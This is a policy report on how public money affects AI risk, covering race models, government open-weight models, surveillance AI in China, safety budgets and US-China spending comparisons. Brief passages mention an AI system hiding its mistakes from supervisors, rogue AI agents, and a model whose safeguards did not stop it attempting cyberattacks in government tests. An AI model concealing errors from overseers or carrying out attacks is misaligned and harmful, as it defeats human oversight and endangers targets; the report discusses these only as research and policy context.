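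Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase risk. In the two-team example, the average risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 50% when nobody knows any of them. Later work disputes this. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge of capabilities improves welfare when the race is less decisive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

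Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that public money could also reduce racing. In the model, two companies face a risk of disaster whenever the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Both companies race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, so publicly funded safety research could discourage racing as well as make models safer. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

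Subsidies for computing power have less predictable effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, where better performance makes safety harder to achieve. Suppose that doubling the computing power spent on safety multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.4, but doubling the computing power spent on performance halves them. If cheaper computing power leads every developer to double both, the odds fall by about 30%. A small subsidy to one developer can also reduce safety, but a huge one can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner is free to be careful. No current programme comes close to that size at the frontier.

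In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories racing one another take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under a common speed rule they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4%. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The more useful result is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A government that paid a single developer to go slowly would therefore get little risk reduction for its money.

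Public money might also relieve the commercial pressure to cut corners. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every company more resources always speeds up development. With few competitors, the extra resources also leave more room for safety and can lower the risk, but with many they raise it. Nobody knows whether the industry has few enough companies for extra resources to lower the risk.

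Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a public developer that puts safety before speed, since private rivals could respond by becoming more cautious. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* cites Switzerland as a country pursuing something similar. But Switzerland's public model, Apertus, is far behind the frontier, so leading developers have little reason to respond to it.

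In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants to race each other. In each round, players chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but it increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%.

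Further analysis showed that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title implies. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone.

Most of these models depend on a large reward for coming first. Critics writing in Lawfare doubt that this reward exists, because rivals quickly copy AI advances and AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. Customers can also push developers towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI and bear costs when it behaves unsafely. These companies will pay more for safer AI, and competition among them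 generally leads the AI's provider to invest more in safety.

A state subsidy to one of the richest AI developers probably changes the race very little, because most of what it funds would happen anyway. Funding a new competitor near the frontier could have a larger effect, as could convincing another government that it is losing the race.

### Spread of capability

Governments also pay for models that anyone can download. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counted 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China in January 2026. Of these, 37 had released their weights (26 under permissive licences), six had promised to, and only three were clearly closed.

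Many of these projects build on a private company's work. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, 17 trained one from scratch and four did both. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. Greece's Krikri model, which is adapted from Llama, mainly improves on Llama's ability in Greek. Anyone who wanted Llama's other abilities could already download Llama itself. Some projects add more than language skills. For example, developers in the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think, a reasoning model, on Qwen.

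Public money could matter more if companies stop releasing their best models openly. Meta has said that its Muse Spark model isn't suitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Chavez reports that Alibaba is also becoming more closed. If companies do stop, governments might pay to train their own open models. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea already have projects that aim for the frontier. A government could then release a model with abilities that a private company had decided to withhold.

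China's government promotes open-source models as part of its industrial policy, according to RAND, and some Chinese open models are already capable enough to raise concerns about misuse. British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model took full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
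| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The testers switched off some safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, so customers would get less help from those models than the table implies. China's national AI fund owns part of Moonshot, but that doesn't show that state money paid for Kimi K3.

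Opponents of open weights worry most about losing control, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the developer probably wouldn't have detected the attack. But keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse, since the group carried out this attack with a closed model.

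Supporters reply that open weights let outsiders test a model, retrain it and study how it works without the developer's permission. Gan adds that if every laboratory published its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model of the race they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real laboratories, however, publish late and keep much of their research private, and the work they do publish also helps foreign rivals.

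Openly releasing most of today's government-backed models probably adds little danger, because people who want to misuse AI can download better ones. There is a stronger case that release helps outside scrutiny, since researchers can still learn from a weaker model. The balance could change if a public project released the most capable open model available.

### Surveillance and repression

The strongest evidence linking state spending on AI to harm comes from Chinese policing. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the government suppress unrest, and whether that use helps the companies that sell it. The study matched 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial recognition companies.

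Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, with only a small increase beforehand. A third factor, such as rapid local growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the variation in unrest caused by local weather, which affects whether people protest, and found similar results.

One study tested whether AI bought by police reduces unrest by comparing how different places responded to weather that usually leads to protests. Comparing only the amount of unrest would have been misleading, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves reduced the unrest. Police forces that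 bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract from an area with high recent unrest, a company had released about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Its chance of starting to export tripled. This fits the earlier evidence that police contracts increase innovation, but these contracts came from places where the police had a political motive.

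Beraja and colleagues infer that motive from the timing, since the contracts don't state it. They call most of the new products small advances and don't argue that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Still, their study design makes it hard to dismiss the finding that the technology reduced protest.

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 announced international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

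| | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China's surveillance AI sales lean towards less democratic governments, although mature democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, probably in part because they are richer. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The equivalent American figure was close to zero. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern, because adjusting for it barely changed the result.

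Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance technology from China in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections declined at around the same time. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A government that is already rigging elections might buy cameras as part of a wider crackdown. It might also have found another supplier if China had refused to sell. The data come from public announcements, and Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of the deals, so the number of deals is a rough guide to how much surveillance technology each country bought.

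Both studies concern facial recognition, which is much narrower than frontier AI, so they don't show how much a general-purpose model would help a police force. But they show that police budgets may fund the purchases most closely linked to repression, and a tracker of frontier AI programmes would miss those.

### Conditions on public money

A government can make its support conditional on safety, for example by requiring a developer to protect its weights from theft, allow outside tests before release, or report serious incidents. The best-documented conditions on public technology money serve other aims. For example, American chip subsidies came with construction milestones, and Guangzhou requires a minimum return from its AI fund. Officials don't always enforce such conditions; the Commerce Department dropped Intel's remaining milestones.

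In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main recent safety agreement between the US government and developers. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. The audits could still make models safer, but the accord isn't a condition of public funding, so a company that breaks its commitments loses no public money under it.

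A safety condition on state funding works only if breaking it costs the recipient more than keeping it. Suppose a startup receives computing time worth $10 million and must allow outside tests that would cost it $1 million in delays. If officials check one project in 20 and reclaim the full value from any startup that skipped the tests, the expected penalty for skipping them is $500,000. Checking one project in five would raise that penalty to $2 million, making it cheaper for the startup to comply.

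Some duties are much easier to check than others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and real safety work can also make models more capable. A rule that reserved 20% of subsidised computing for safety would therefore tempt recipients to relabel capability research as safety research. Officials could more easily confirm that a named outside group had tested a model before its release.

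Even a perfectly enforced safety quota might reduce risk less than expected. In Gan's racing model, requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common speed rule lowers it to 4%. The numbers depend on the scenario, but a quota leaves each laboratory free to keep racing with the rest of its computing power.

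Governments can also increase investment in safety through fines, audits or subsidies, according to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Fines and audits need no extra public funds but reduce the profits from using AI, which could slow its adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but they use public money.

The developers with the most dangerous models may refuse conditional state funding because they can raise billions elsewhere. Smaller developers are more likely to accept it, though their models usually pose less risk. Governments have more bargaining power when they control things that money can't quickly buy, such as a grid connection or permission to import chips. Their strongest powers may be unrelated to funding. For example, the American licensing order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its users.

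The conditions a government attaches to its investment can also conflict. Requiring a developer to guard a model's weights makes little sense if the same programme requires it to publish them, so the government has to decide which it wants before it writes the contract.

### The state as owner and regulator

Owning part of a developer gives a government a financial reason to avoid costly safety rules. Suppose the US government owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. A new safety rule that cut the developer's value by 10% would cost the government $5 billion on paper. That loss is small compared with the federal budget, but officials might still want to avoid having to explain it.

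In the closest documented case, the US government became a large shareholder in Intel and reduced its oversight of the company's projects in the same deal. This is only weak evidence about AI safety, because the milestones it relaxed concerned factories and it might have relaxed them without taking shares.

Ownership could also bring closer oversight. Officials with a board seat or a right to information might learn of a safety problem before the public does. The US government got neither with its Intel stake. China's government regulates DeepSeek and owns 0.28% of it through the national AI fund, but the stake adds almost nothing to the power it already has over Chinese companies.

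A state that owns shares in several rivals might prefer a slower race. Abu Dhabi's MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it can profit whichever wins. In the two-team race model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 is enough to make both teams take full precautions. But the developers' managers make the safety decisions, and MGX's known stakes are too small to change how much those managers want to win.

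A government that needs a developer's products can have a conflict of interest without owning any shares. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chinese police rely on facial recognition companies to help control unrest, and *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al.) suggests that this reliance may make the state less likely to seize the companies' property. This reliance could also make officials reluctant to restrict what the companies do with personal data. A government's need for a developer's products may influence its decisions more than a stake in the developer, which is easy to track.

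### Indicators to track

| Route | Indicator | How firmly it is tied to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Developers near the frontier that couldn't continue without public money | Weakly. Most models link more competitors to more risk, but nobody has measured this among AI companies |
| Racing | Budgets that rival governments announce | Very weakly. The effect depends on how developers react |
| Spread of capability | Misuse test scores of publicly funded open models, compared with the best open model already available | Moderately. The tests measure dangerous abilities, but not how often people use them |
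| Spread of capability | Number of publicly funded open models | Very weakly. Most add little to what people can already download |
| Surveillance | Police purchases of facial recognition after unrest | Firmly for China, where the technology reduced protest. Less firmly elsewhere |
| Surveillance | Exports of surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies | Moderately. Sales rise with unrest, but their effect on repression is uncertain |
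| Conditions | Awards with a testing, security or disclosure duty, and payments that officials withhold for breaches | Weakly. Enforcement shows that a duty is real, but not that it prevents harm |
| State ownership | Safety rules or reporting duties that a government relaxes after buying shares | Weakly. Intel is a single case and didn't involve AI safety |

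## How much public money goes to AI safety?

The British government plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models and researches ways to make them safer. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about $10 million. Both governments also pay for work that may or may not count as safety, such as cyber defence. Safety made up about 17% of Britain's autumn 2026 AI package on a narrow definition and 59% on a broad one.

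### Published budgets

| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned budget |
| AISI | £240 million | Four years from 2026/27 | Planned budget, £60 million a year |
| AISI, extra money | £120 million | Not stated | Announced in the 2026 Budget |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | First round | Awarded, partly with private money |
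| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation |
| CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | Announced in the 2024 federal budget |
| "Safe & Trusted AI" strand (India) | About 21 crore rupees (roughly $2 million) | Five years | Calculated from the approved programme |

AISI's yearly funding figures come from the research plans of Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025). They show a 9% cut followed by a flat budget, which inflation will erode. DSIT says the money maintains current operations. AISI's website still lists its funding as £66 million a year.

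The extra £120 million could greatly increase AISI's annual budget, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give a period for spending it. If the government spread it over the three years from 2027/28, AISI would have £100 million a year. If it spent everything in one year, the budget would triple and then fall back to £60 million.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities also contributed, so the public part is probably well below the remaining £21.4 million. Two other British public funders support the project too, so adding its total to their budgets and AISI's would count some money twice.

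One of those funders, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched its own programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with £59 million. ARIA's whole budget for 2026/27 is £220 million, but that covers many fields besides AI. AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to a UK government press release, with grants of up to £200,000.

In the United States, Congress allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. That money comes out of at least $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

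The Trump administration wants to raise CAISI's funding to $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would cut the agency's total funding by more than half, and CAISI is the only programme whose funding it would increase. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had joined 25 other organisations in asking Congress for more money for NIST and CAISI. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

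None of this is law yet. By late November the Senate had passed none of its 2027 spending bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and a temporary law was keeping most funding at 2026 levels until 11 December.

### What counts as safety?

Funders use "AI safety" for several kinds of work. Suppose a government pays for four projects on an AI system that helps doctors read scans:

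- **Robustness:** keeping the system accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner.
- **Security:** stopping an intruder from tampering with it.
- **Fairness:** checking whether it misses more tumours in some ethnic groups than in others.
- **Alignment:** studying whether a more capable system might hide its mistakes from the doctors who supervise it.

All four could prevent harm, but only the last directly addresses the worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. If a government reported a single safety total for all four, it could double that total without spending more on preventing loss of control.

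Agency names and total budgets are also poor guides to safety spending. AISI and CAISI both began as "AI Safety Institutes" but later dropped the word "safety", so a keyword search for "safety" could miss them. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act as well as studying advanced models, so counting its whole budget would overstate EU spending on safety research.

Even CAISI's work is only partly about helping officials judge danger, and some of it is closer to intelligence about competitors. Of the $16 million increase, NIST would spend $11 million on rapid tests of models' performance, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". CAISI would also analyse Chinese models and track AI progress around the world.

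The British package has the same problem on a larger scale. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body, puts the package at more than £700 million and lists over £415 million of it under AI security:

| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 120 | Testing models and researching how to reduce their risks |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats with AI, and developing medical countermeasures |
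| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in important computer systems with AI |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | 60 | Defending against cyber attacks with AI |

The last three items make up 71% of the £415 million. They could limit the damage if someone used AI to attack a hospital or design a pathogen, but they wouldn't make any model safer. OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. These credits aren't public money, and their stated value depends on prices the companies set themselves.

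Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports another £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This spending is much closer to the narrow meaning of safety than the cyber shield is, but techUK's total doesn't seem to include it.

### Britain's safety share

The share for Britain's whole AI budget is harder to calculate because the total is uncertain. The 2025 Spending Review provided £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI's share of that funding was 12%.

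UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, also committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. UKRI will spend some of that on DSIT's behalf, so the two sums may overlap. Together they total between £2 billion and £3.6 billion. If the autumn package is all new money, the total rises to between £2.7 billion and £4.3 billion.

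| Definition of safety | Safety money, £ million | Share of £2.7 billion | Share of £4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: AISI only | 360 | 13% | 8% |
| Broad: AISI and the rest of techUK's AI security list | 655 | 24% | 15% |

The narrow figure counts all of AISI's work as safety and none of what UKRI funds, and neither assumption is quite right. If 5% of UKRI's AI money went to safety research, for example, that would add £80 million and raise the lowest figure in the table from 8% to 10%. The totals also leave out most AI spending by the armed forces and the health service, and including it would lower every share.

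The American share looks far smaller than Britain's. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.2% of the $5.9 billion in federal AI grants and contracts that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, and NIST's whole AI programme would be about 1%. This comparison omits safety research at universities, such as the research on safe machine learning for which the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in 2023, through a programme that a charity helped to fund. But American safety grants would need to be dozens of times that size to match Britain's share.

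### When safety research makes models more capable

The same research can make a model both safer and more capable, so even a perfect classification of grants would not show what effect the funding has. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second.

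Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method helped developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. It also helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted to use, which brought far more money into AI development.

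A public funder in 2017 could reasonably have called this safety research. People still disagree about whether it reduced risk overall. Without it, developers would have had less control over their models, but the race to build better ones might have started later.

Some Alignment Project grants could have similar effects. Researchers at Stanford are using one to make the results of training more predictable, which could help developers steer models away from unsafe behaviour. They will also use it to test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would be a capability advance.

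Conversely, more capable models often do better on safety tests without any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues measured this effect across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on standard tests, such as those for knowledge and mathematics, into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

Scores on many safety tests were closely correlated with models' general capability, including tests of whether a model can recognise ethical behaviour or avoid common misconceptions. Scores on bias tests were much less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

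This matters to funders because a project could meet its safety target just by using a newer model. Suppose models at one level of capability usually score 60 on a safety test, and models at the next level score 70. A funded team moves to the better model and scores 73. The team might report a gain of 13 points, but its own methods would account for only about three. Those three points could still be valuable, so a safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. But a funder should ask how a model of the same capability would have scored without the project.

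Gan models how a laboratory uses its computing power and finds that a regulator could set the share that goes to safety before knowing how well safety research works, with little loss. That changes if safety research also advances capability, because the regulator then doesn't know how much would be lost by requiring a given share.

### How should a laboratory divide its computing power?

Gan's model, published in November 2026, has one laboratory and a regulator. The laboratory can use its chips for capability research, for safety research or to serve customers:

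capability share + safety share + customer share = 100%

The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Development at those shares takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, as in Gan's model of racing laboratories. Total computing power doubles every six months. The regulator tries to reduce the risk without costing customers too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns, and half of the normal learning happens without any dedicated chips:

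speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later date, so the laboratory is better protected if it learns early.

Suppose the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value depends on the square root of the customers' share, so they can go from 45% to about 35%:

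45% × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35%

Safety then gets nearly 15% instead of 5%, and safety learning speeds up by about 36%. If the laboratory uses more of this computing power early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

The chips could come from capability research instead. In the model, halving that research delays the end of the period by about four months, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source involves the smaller loss depends partly on whether the capability researchers' chips can all go straight to serving customers after the period ends. If they can, the delay causes a large loss, and it is better to take chips from customers now. Otherwise, taking them from capability research causes the smaller loss.

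That answer also depends on the starting shares. Gan uses Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. Capability research is the cheaper source in both cases if it takes more than about 64% of a laboratory's computing power.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The 75% risk again comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce that risk to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works, so its results can't be evidence that it does. It also represents rivals only as a deadline and assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months.

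Governments don't pay for computing power in Gan's model, but its numbers allow a rough estimate of what that would cost. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, moving a further 10% of OpenAI's computing power to safety would take about 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than Isambard-AI, ABCI 3.0, Frontier, JUPITER and El Capitan have combined. At $35,000 each, they would cost about $6 billion. AISI's whole £240 million would buy around 9,000 of them.

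Requiring this shift would probably cost a government less than paying for it, although customers or investors would then bear the cost. A subsidy might also pay for safety computing that the laboratory would have funded anyway. Public money is more likely to add to safety work if it funds new methods or independent researchers. The model also supports spending early, which is a reason for Britain to spend AISI's extra £120 million soon.

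### Should governments set a target share?

Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Under a target like this, safety funding would grow whenever AI funding did. By contrast, AISI's planned budget stays at £60 million a year while DSIT's total research budget rises. The public could also, in principle, easily check whether the target was being met. For UKRI's AI programme, a third would be about £530 million over four years.

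Officials could reach the target just by relabelling spending. The autumn package already passes a one-third test if the biosecurity and cyber programmes count as safety spending, but fails it if only AISI does.

A second objection is that safety research may be short of skilled people rather than money. NIST's AI programme had $51 million to spend in 2025 but obligated only $38 million, and it employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff against 81 authorised positions. A shortage of skilled people could explain these gaps, but so could that year's federal hiring freeze. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI could easily earn more at private companies. Most of the specialist posts in CAISI's proposed expansion would pay $144,000 or $169,000 a year. More money could help with such a shortage if Congress let CAISI offer higher salaries.

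The shortage of good projects looks less serious. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited full proposals from 101 and funded 60. At the average grant of £450,000, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. All 41 had passed a first review of quality and feasibility, though some may still have been weak. AISI had planned to take more applications in the summer. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Britain could probably have spent more on alignment research in 2026 without running out of reasonable projects.

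Money helps least where testers lack access or authority. AISI can examine some leading models before release and has priority on Britain's public research computers, so its budget greatly understates its resources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

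Transformer attributes CAISI's weak position partly to politics. The White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In its budget request, NIST promises eight published reports in 2027 with the extra $16 million, compared with four without it. Even if Congress funds all eight, the public might not see any of them.

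A percentage target would do little about that. A legal right to test models before release and publish the results would probably help CAISI more than doubling its budget. Britain has more good applicants for research grants than awards, and a minimum sum for alignment work would be harder to meet by relabelling than a required share of all spending labelled AI.

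## Can one country's accounts tell us about spending in another?

In 2018 the Chinese city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for its AI industry, and American commentators set it against what their own government had been spending on AI research. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, thought such comparisons were likely to mislead. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, proposed a test for them. A Chinese expenditure is comparable with US federal R&D on AI only if it meets four conditions:

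- It comes from the central government.
- It is mainly for AI.
- It is mainly for R&D.
- The government has paid the money, or is likely to.

The figures should also be annual, because the American ones are.

*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that Tianjin's fund fails this test. The money comes from a city, the $15 billion was a target with no annual rate, and companies can spend what they receive on anything. It is also doubtful that the fund counts as AI spending, since it leans towards robotics and reserves 30% of its capital for smart manufacturing.

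### Two counts for 2018

Colvin and colleagues then applied the test to four national channels through which Chinese scientists and companies compete for money. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) pays mainly for basic research. The National Key R&D Programs fund work on practical problems, and the AI megaproject is a long-term national programme with its own budget. The fourth channel is guidance funds. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, had already studied Chinese spending for CSET, and Colvin and colleagues set the two groups' results side by side:

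| Channel | IDA, $ million | AI share of the money IDA examined | CSET, $ million | AI share of the money CSET examined | Comparable with US federal AI R&D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC | 32 | 1.0% | 18–54 | 1.1–3.2% | Yes |
| Key R&D Programs | 24 | 0.7% | 62–267 | 3–13% | Partly |
| AI megaproject | 82 | 63% | 131 | 100% | Partly |
| Total | 138 | | 211–452 | | |
| Guidance funds | Left out | | Left out | | No |

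Acharya and Arnold asked readers not to cite their figures for individual programmes in isolation, because they calculated those figures only as steps towards a national estimate. The comparison is still useful for finding out why the totals differ.

Most of the gap in the Key R&D Programs comes from differences in what counts as AI. US officials sort federal computing research into 11 categories and put each project in only one, so a robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics. Colvin and colleagues applied the same rule to China. A keyword search gave them 61 possible AI projects, but after reading the descriptions they classified only 11 as AI. They put another 33 in other categories, such as networking, robotics and health technology, and the rest fitted none of the categories.

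If they had counted all 44 classified projects as AI, the share would have risen from 0.7% to about 3.5%. That is close to CSET's lower figure of 3%, which covers projects that mention AI or an AI method such as neural networks. CSET's upper figure also includes projects on robotics, autonomy and "smart" systems. So the two groups seem to agree fairly well about what China was funding but disagree about how much of it was AI.

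Colvin and colleagues classed 10 of the megaproject's 16 research tasks as AI and assumed that each task received an equal share of the budget. CSET's figure is the whole budget.

The narrow American rule also lowers the American figures. For 2020, the US government requested $654 million for projects in its AI category and another $319 million for AI work in other categories. Comparing IDA's $138 million for China with the combined $973 million would understate China's relative spending, because nobody has added the equivalent Chinese work in robotics or networking.

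IDA's comparison doesn't fully meet IDA's own standards. The megaproject's $82 million budget probably covers the whole life of its projects, normally three to five years. Spreading it over that time would cut the annual total from $138 million to between $72 million and $83 million. Also, the American figures are budget requests, which aren't evidence that anybody spent the money.

### From $138 million to a few billion dollars

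Acharya and Arnold's main estimate is much higher, at a few billion dollars for 2018. They multiplied the Chinese finance ministry's figures for all government R&D by AI's share of the programmes they could examine. They used the NSFC's share for all basic research, and the Key R&D Programs' share for applied research and experimental development.

| Type of R&D | Total, billion yuan | Assumed AI share | AI R&D, billion yuan | AI R&D, $ billion |
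|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| Military | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 |

The military estimate is mostly guesswork. The finance ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained, and Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it might be military and that about 60% was R&D. They also assumed that the armed forces spent roughly the same share on AI as civilian agencies did.

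The two groups' civilian estimates can be reconciled by adjusting for the research they cover and how they define AI. IDA found $56 million in the NSFC and the Key R&D Programs together. Applying its shares of 1.0% and 0.7% to the finance ministry's totals would give about $0.5 billion for all civilian research, nine times as much. CSET's broader definition of AI raises that by a factor of three or four, to the $1.7 billion at the bottom of its civilian range.

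Colvin and colleagues reject the first of these steps and conclude that no credible national total is possible. The two programmes account for only about 10% of Chinese government R&D outside defence, and both groups examined them because they were known to include AI projects. AI could make up a much smaller share of the other 90%, which is also harder to examine because some of the money goes straight to state institutes without a public competition. CSET's range is still useful as a rough guide, as long as nobody quotes it as a measurement.

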